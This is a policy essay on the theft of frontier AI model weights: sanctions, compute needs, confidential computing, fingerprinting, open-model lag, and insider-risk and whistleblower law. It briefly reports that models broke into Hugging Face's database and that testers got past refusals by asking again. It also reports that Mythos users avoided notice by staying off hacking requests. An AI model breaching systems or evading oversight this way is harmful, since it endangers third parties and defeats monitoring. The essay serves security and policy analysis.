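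Some of these tools also conflict. Once the United States has frozen a company's property, the company generally needs a government licence to pay an American who has won damages from it. If Hytera had been under full sanctions, Motorola might still be waiting for most of its $232 million. A victim that mainly wants its money should therefore sue before asking the US government for sanctions, while one that mainly wants to keep a rival from growing may prefer sanctions even if it is never paid.

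## What can be done about a stolen model

Lawsuits and sanctions put pressure on the people and firms involved with a stolen model, but they don't stop a copy from working. No leading developer has publicly confirmed losing its weights, but their defences are weaker than the stakes warrant. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, which leaves both exposed to capable states.

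### Why nobody can call a copy back

According to Tom's Hardware, the people who got into Claude Mythos through an Anthropic contractor avoided making hacking requests so that Anthropic wouldn't notice and shut them out. Someone running a stolen copy in another country doesn't need to take that precaution. The copy doesn't contact the developer, so the developer can't read the requests or close an account.

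The filters that screen requests and answers usually run as separate programs, so they stay behind on the developer's servers. Refusals are trained into the weights, so a thief would get those too, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training without much trouble. The institute's testers didn't need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A thief who took a helpful-only version would have no refusals to remove.

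The developer cannot recall the file either. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta fought to have the copies taken down, then released the next version openly a few months later. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that hosts eventually withdrew the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 after people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material, but copies still circulate widely.

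Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from the big hosting sites significantly hinders casual misuse, though determined people can still find or keep a copy. Takedowns also only work on public copies, and a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to post a model it had stolen.

### What a thief still needs

A stolen model is useless without computers that have enough memory to hold it. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, plus room for the conversations in progress. The table assumes a trillion parameters, an extra 25% of memory for conversations, and Nvidia's GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each.

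| Storage per parameter | Weights | With working memory | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2 TB | 2.5 TB | 9 |
| 1 byte | 1 TB | 1.25 TB | 5 |
| Half a byte | 0.5 TB | 0.63 TB | 3 |

A real model gives similar numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its compressed weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter, and one popular program for running models requires at least eight GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best closed models may be as large or larger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that 2.8 trillion is near the top of the plausible range for Anthropic's Claude Opus and near the bottom for Mythos.

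A state could easily obtain eight chips. China cannot legally buy GB300s from the United States, but it could use about twice as many chips with half the memory. A firm that wants to sell access to the model needs far more, since each additional customer takes up memory and computing time. The same article cites a configuration of 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3, from a report on open models by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

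A small group could rent eight chips for about $29,000 a month, assuming a price of $5 per chip per hour. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, but most hobbyists could not. A group with a single chip would do better with a smaller open model that fits on it, though that model would be much less capable. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fitted on one chip scored 40, which was 23 points below the leader.

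Software is a smaller obstacle to running a stolen model than it used to be. Moonshot published parts of the system it uses to run Kimi K3 along with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But a stolen model will have its own design, so the thief also needs the code that describes how its weights fit together, or engineers who can work it out. An insider who can reach the weights can probably copy that code too.

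Using a stolen model privately, for hacking or to train another model on its answers, is much harder to notice than selling access to it.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

Confidential computing, which decrypts a model's weights only inside a protected part of a chip, could make a copied file unusable outside the developer's own machines.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
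2. The chip maker builds a different secret into each chip, where ordinary software can't read it.
3. When a machine starts up, its chip uses the secret to sign a report identifying the chip and the software running on it.
4. The key server checks the report against a list of approved chips and software. If both match, it sends the key in a form that only that chip can open.

An employee who copies the encrypted file and flies home has a terabyte of data they cannot read without the key. If someone steals a whole server, the developer can remove its chips from the list of those allowed to receive the key, and the server will not get the key again after a restart.

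These protections have to be in place before the theft and cover every copy of the model. One unencrypted version left over from training defeats them. An insider with authority over the approved software could also defeat them by adding a program that writes the weights out. Physical attacks are harder to rule out, because a thief who has shipped a server abroad can spend months working on the chip in private. The tamper-proof device that *AI Security Priorities* calls for would help, but the field still has to develop it.

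The encryption must also last longer than the model stays valuable. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer "post-quantum" standards. Spies sometimes collect encrypted data and keep it until they can read it, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". This is a serious worry for diplomatic cables, which can still do damage after ten years, but less so for weights, because a thief who had to wait three years to decrypt them could probably get a better model free by then.

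### Recognising a stolen model

A fingerprint is a feature of a model that survives copying and lets the model's owner show that a suspect model derives from it. Motorola's coding errors served the same purpose when they turned up in Hytera's radios.

For the simplest kind of fingerprint, the developer trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret prompts, then tries the same prompts on the suspect model. Suppose there are ten prompts, and an unrelated model would give each odd answer by chance one time in a hundred. If the thief's further training has erased two of the answers and eight still match, the probability of that many matching by chance is about 4 in a million billion, provided the ten are independent. The main difficulty is that the thief may find the prompts and train the model to stop giving the odd answers, or never let the owner query it.

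*EverTracer* (2025) presents a way to make the planted feature harder to spot, by giving the model extra training on ordinary news text instead of strange prompts and answers. A model tends to assign different probabilities to the words in text it has memorised than to those in close paraphrases, and the test measures that difference. The owner must therefore be able to see those probabilities, which many paid services hide. *EverTracer* also tested the method only on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the models most worth stealing.

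Some fingerprints do not have to be planted in a model beforehand. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the weights vary in different parts of a model, and argues that the resulting pattern persists through further training. On this basis, the paper alleges that Huawei derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei's AI lab denied this. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the dispute concerned credit and licensing rather than theft. The method's main limit is that it requires access to the suspect model's weights. The researchers could make the comparison only because Huawei had published its weights too, whereas a thief could keep a stolen model on private servers.

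Fingerprints are most useful against a company that sells a stolen model, because a match could support a lawsuit or a sanctions listing. They don't help against a state that uses one in secret. A match also doesn't show who took the file or whether the seller knew where it came from.

### Keeping computing power from the thief

Governments can make chips harder to get by controlling exports or requiring cloud companies to check their customers. The arithmetic above suggests that these measures can limit how many copies of a stolen model run at once, and so how many people the thief can serve or how many attacks can proceed in parallel. They also limit the thief's ability to train a successor, which takes far more computing power than running the stolen model. But they cannot stop someone from running one copy on eight chips, which a smuggler can move or a front company can rent.

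A single attack costs little to run. AISI tested models on a simulated break-in to a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and one attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. Cloud companies would also struggle to notice a stolen model on their machines, because a customer running one looks much like a customer running an open model. Confidential computing, which would help protect weights from theft, could also hide stolen weights because it prevents the cloud company from seeing what a customer is running.

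### Giving defenders a head start

If the developer can't stop the stolen model from working, it can make the model's abilities less useful to the thief. Unlike most theft victims, the developer still has what was stolen, so it can run the model against its own and its partners' systems, find the security flaws the thief would find, and get them fixed first.

Anthropic has already tried something like this without a theft. It gave Mythos Preview to a limited number of companies and non-profits, and Mozilla used it to find and fix more than 270 flaws in Firefox, Tom's Hardware reported. After a theft, the developer would need to tell software makers and governments quickly what the model can do. Companies may hesitate to admit this unless they have already decided whom to call. *AI Security Priorities* ranks shared incident response plans third among the most cost-effective improvements, which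 seems right, since a plan costs little to write.

Some defenders can respond to attacks faster than others. Hugging Face, whose database OpenAI's models broke into in July, used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in its defense. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both can be true, since Mozilla can send a fix to millions of browsers in days, while a hospital may run equipment that its maker no longer updates.

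### How fast a stolen model loses value

Some people think the theft of a model matters little because open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon catch up with the stolen one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) supports part of this view. It describes the gap between open and closed models as narrow, finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull away, and reports that open models already match them on several economically valuable tasks.

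Several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of task that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long ago a public closed model first reached the best open model's score. AISI has tests for hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a separate index for it.

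| Who measured | What | When (2026) | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December | 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |

If these figures are accurate, a thief who sells ordinary chatbot services from a stolen model has a few months before customers can get an equally good service without the legal risk. AISI also found that the hacking gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, was shrinking.

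The figures probably understate how far open models lag, because companies can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now". He meant that the leaders now improve more each month, so a shorter lag can still mean a large difference in ability.

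The gap also starts before a model is announced. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Adding those six weeks to a four-month lag gives a thief inside the company about five and a half months with the model before an open equivalent appears. For hacking, where the lag is six to seven months, the thief would have about eight months. An egress limit that stretched the copying over three months would use up more than half of the shorter period, which is another reason to limit connection speeds even where doing so can't prevent a theft.

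Those months matter most to anyone worried about dangerous abilities. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A theft gives the thief those abilities at the start of that period. The model's later decline in value doesn't undo attacks carried out in the meantime, such as one on a hospital.

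The cryptography announcement is the best evidence for this view, because it concerns weaknesses that models found before anyone outside the companies could use those models. The two companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. A foreign intelligence service with the unreleased weights could look for the same weaknesses now, while almost everyone still depends on the old encryption methods.

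If open models are only four to seven months behind, they may find the weaknesses by the middle of 2027 anyway, and many organisations will not have replaced their encryption by then. OpenAI and Anthropic say that American labs are not the only ones doing research. A theft would then bring forward a danger that was already coming. How much that matters depends on what defenders would have done with the time. When a fix takes days, as with a browser, a few months are enough to remove most of the danger, so losing them does more harm than it would when a fix takes ten years.

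The argument that a theft matters little is therefore reasonable for a model already on sale, because others will soon match its abilities and defenders have had time to study its flaws. It is weak for an unreleased or helpful-only model with a dangerous ability that no open model has. It also depends on followers catching up on every ability at about the same rate, but Kimi K3 came close to the leaders on popular tests while lagging far behind in hacking and mathematics.

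Anthropic seems to have taken the second view. A spokesperson quoted in Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. The spokesperson was responding to an awkward report about the company's defences, so there is reason to discount the announcement a little. But six weeks is more than a third of a four-month lead, and a company that thought theft hardly mattered would have little reason to give up that much time.

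## Nationality, whistleblowers and the rights of staff

Insider-risk rules apply to everyone who works at an AI company, and almost none of those people will steal anything. Foreign staff, especially Chinese citizens, attract extra suspicion because of where they come from, as do safety researchers because their work often involves telling outsiders what goes on inside the company.

### The dispute over foreign staff

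Some Trump administration officials see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint in October 2026. The companies could hardly operate without foreign researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of those at American institutions, about 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures are four years old and include universities, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all still employ large numbers of foreign nationals.

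The strongest case for extra screening is based on Chinese engineers' circumstances and doesn't assume that they are less honest. China won't extradite its own citizens, so the threat of an American prison is a weaker deterrent for someone who can go home to Shanghai than for a colleague from Ohio. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure an engineer's parents there. American export law already takes citizenship into account. Showing certain controlled chip technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence.

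Thieves are so rare that even if one nationality had several times the average risk, almost all staff of that nationality would be honest. A rule aimed at Chinese citizens would also miss many insiders. Peter Williams, who sold L3Harris's hacking tools, is Australian. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, and Ahmad Abouammo, who took Saudi money while working at Twitter, were American citizens. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the rule could recruit someone it didn't cover.

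The rule would have flagged Linwei Ding, but he had worked at Google for about three years before his first large upload, so screening him in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security start-up Above Security, told the Journal that checking someone's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop later. His company sells software for spotting such threats, but Ding's case supports his point.

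Turning researchers away can also give a rival country expertise it might otherwise have to steal. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

An American company could not legally adopt a blanket ban based on nationality. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Immigration law mostly stops them from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. Engineers on temporary visas have much less protection, so a nationality rule would affect them most.

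The point about extradition is still a good reason to limit what any one person can take, and to act quickly when a suspect has somewhere safe to go, but a poor reason to treat more than a third of the best researchers as suspects, especially as Americans can also move to countries without extradition treaties.

### What the prosecution record shows

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to pursue trade-secret theft and espionage linked to China. The department never published a full list of cases or defined what belonged on it, so journalists at MIT Technology Review compiled a list of 77 in December 2021.

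| China Initiative cases, December 2021 | People |
|---|---|
| Charged | 148 |
| Of Chinese heritage | 130 |
| Pleaded guilty or convicted | 40 |
| Still facing charges | 95 |
| Still facing charges, but missing or impossible to extradite | 71 |

Prosecutors had convicted about 75 per cent of the 53 defendants whose cases had ended, often on lesser charges than they first brought. Federal prosecutors normally convict about nine defendants in ten, so the initiative did worse than usual. Critics often cite a lower rate, 40 out of 148, but this is a little unfair because it includes 71 people whom the police could not reach and the courts could not try.

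Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Over time the initiative focused increasingly on academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding, and several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. The initiative also included real espionage cases, such as that of the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun.

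Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's head of national security, closed the China Initiative in February 2022. He thought that real security concerns had driven the prosecutors, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

In a 2018 law review article, the lawyer Andrew Kim examined 136 Economic Espionage Act cases, with 187 defendants, from 1997 to 2015. People with Chinese names made up 17 per cent of defendants until 2009 and 52 per cent after that. About one in five defendants with Asian names was never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for those with Western names. Convicted defendants with Asian names also received sentences about twice as long.

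Kim's figures can't show whether Chinese engineers steal more often than others. They cover people whom prosecutors charged, and the share with Chinese names could have risen because more of them stole or because the FBI investigated them more. Names are also a rough guide to heritage and don't show citizenship. Part of the gap in sentences may come from federal guidelines, which recommend more prison time for sending a secret abroad.

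The failure rates are more revealing. If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence against both groups, they should have failed about equally often against each. But the sample is small, and different results in a dozen cases would change the conclusion. None of these studies focused on AI companies.

There is better evidence that the initiative frightened people. Between December 2021 and March 2022, researchers surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and published the results in 2023. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

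### When a warning looks like a leak

An investigator looking for a thief will notice employees who open documents outside their own project or discuss unreleased work with outsiders, but a researcher who thinks the company is doing something dangerous may also do both.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, after he had himself warned about insiders. By his own account, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises, the human resources department had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and given him an official warning for sending his security memo to the board. He disputed the alleged leak, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

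The dismissals of October 2026 began with a story on the news site The Information. It reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, describes how security staff called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, was the leaker. They found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on the encrypted app Signal.

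A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same hour. It said publicly that day that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It defended the dismissals again on 9 October, after the researchers published a letter. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's statement that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

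The researchers say that nobody gave them a written explanation, and each describes a different spoken one.

- Korbak says it was the way he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation.
- Balesni told The Indian Express' readers, in a post the paper relayed, that it was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs which hide a model's reasoning. He says he had removed company secrets from it and had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it.
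- Wang says it was reading an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

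OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding the source. Someone can leak an insight about a model's design in one sentence, and disappearing messages destroy the record that would show whether they did. The same record would clear an innocent person, and Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so using them proves little either way. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the break-in, which gave Korbak a work reason to talk to him. The lack of written reasons is harder to defend, because people can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

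Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why this justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the company may hear fewer such warnings.

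### What the law protects

Two laws distinguish reporting a danger from stealing a secret. One is section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a federal exception to trade-secret law. The other is the staff chapter of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

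| | Section 1833(b) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone, including contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | A suspected violation of law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules |
| Whom they can tell | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | The attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with power to investigate |
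| What it protects against | Liability under trade-secret law | Retaliation by the employer |

A federal exception lets an engineer give a trade secret to a lawyer or the FBI to report a crime without being liable for theft. Companies must tell staff about this exception in their confidentiality agreements. A company that doesn't can still sue an employee who takes secrets, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees.

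The exception does not cover breaking into files, and it does not stop an employer from dismissing the whistleblower. It is also unclear how much material an employee can take. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's suit against an employee who had carried documents out of the office and given them to his lawyer. The judge needed to know more about what the employee had taken and why.

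SB 53 gives staff stronger protection against retaliation. An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for independent reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports with directors every quarter.

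California's new AI law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a single incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that employees would struggle to show that a risk meets this threshold and that the law leaves out contractors and outside auditors. She also thinks it unclear whether telling a member of Congress counts as protected reporting. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees in the state who report suspected violations of the law.

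Neither law protects a disclosure to a private safety group or a journalist. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post in which Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, made this point about the OpenAI dismissals and added that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. That seems right as a general rule, since otherwise anyone could leak a training recipe to people close to a rival and call it a safety concern. But the researchers also raised their worries inside OpenAI, and Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. If they could show that they were covered employees and that these conversations contributed to their dismissal, they might have a case under SB 53. They would still have to connect a less readable model to a catastrophic risk.

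Contracts can silence staff even when no secret is involved. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars agreements that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it would not have helped Kokotajlo speak to the public.

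A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close some of these gaps by protecting current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a security vulnerability, including a lapse that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. An engineer could therefore report poorly secured model weights without having to believe that the lapse could cause 50 deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

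In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that the sponsors of a separate federal AI package want national rules to replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress replaced California's SB 53 without keeping its whistleblower provisions, safety researchers would lose their most specific protection.

### Watching staff and holding leavers

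American employers have wide freedom to monitor their own systems, but California requires them to tell staff what personal information they collect, and lets staff ask to see it. The state also requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before it is recorded, so a company can't secretly record its own confidential meetings to catch a spy.

Personal phones are more sensitive. California's labour code generally bars employers from asking staff for their personal messages, except those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The employer may use those messages only for that investigation. The exception may cover chats with a suspected leaker, but it does not allow the employer to search the whole phone.

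European rules on monitoring staff are stricter. Data protection law requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the employer had not told him beforehand how far the monitoring went. In Germany a company with a works council, an elected body representing staff, needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor them. An American developer may therefore need to redesign a system that searches every upload before using it in its European offices.

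Companies also differ in how long they can keep departing employees away from competitors. California voids almost all non-compete agreements, and since 2024 it has done so wherever the employee signed them, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Trade-secret law still applies, but the old employer has little time to check what the researcher copied.

British employers often use "garden leave", in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll but doesn't work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. German law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays at least half the person's previous earnings. These periods give a company time to search its logs, and some of what the leaver knows will be out of date by the end. They also keep researchers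 out of a fast-changing field, sometimes for a year.

Waiting periods do much less to stop someone who intends to flee, because they mostly restrain people who are willing to obey them. An engineer on garden leave in London can fly to Riyadh that evening, and the company would then be trying to enforce a British contract in Saudi Arabia. California's ban therefore deprives companies of some protection against ordinary job changes, but very little against the thefts that are hardest to pursue.

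### Rules that reduce the conflict

A company can vet staff according to their access instead of their nationality. RAND's third security level lets only 20 people copy a model's weights, and a company can examine all 20 closely regardless of nationality. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for vetting suited to people who can reach sensitive AI capabilities. In its training, OpenAI already warns all staff, whatever their nationality, about approaches from strangers. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground.

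Nobody has compared thefts under access rules with thefts under nationality rules, so the support for access rules comes from individual cases, in which the insiders had various nationalities but nearly all had wide access. Access rules can become nationality rules in practice if managers quietly refuse permissions to Chinese colleagues, so a company should check whose requests it turns down.

Independent review would help companies handle accusations against staff. Before a dismissal, someone outside the security team and the employee's chain of command, such as an outside lawyer reporting to the board, could examine the evidence and ask whether the employee had recently raised a concern. The company could suspend the employee's access in the meantime and give its reasons in writing. There is little evidence that this works, though the Justice Department made a similar change after the China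 Initiative, when it gave national security prosecutors in Washington a bigger role in reviewing cases against academics. A second reviewer might also catch thefts that the first one missed. Google closed its inquiry into Ding after one video call, without reading most of the evidence in its logs.

Staff who work with auditors need to know what they can discuss. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, and told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, including model architectures. Korbak has called for clear rules of this kind. Anthropic's rule would not settle every case, since Balesni's proposal was about architectures in general. But under it, he would have known where to stop, and OpenAI could have cited a specific rule if he had broken it.

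Protected reporting channels have the best evidence behind them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in 2024 that tips exposed 43 per cent of the workplace frauds it studied, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This is a correlation, and may simply reflect that well-run companies encourage more reports. Neither study was about stolen secrets, but a tip also exposed Ding.

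From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that employees of AI companies make under SB 53.
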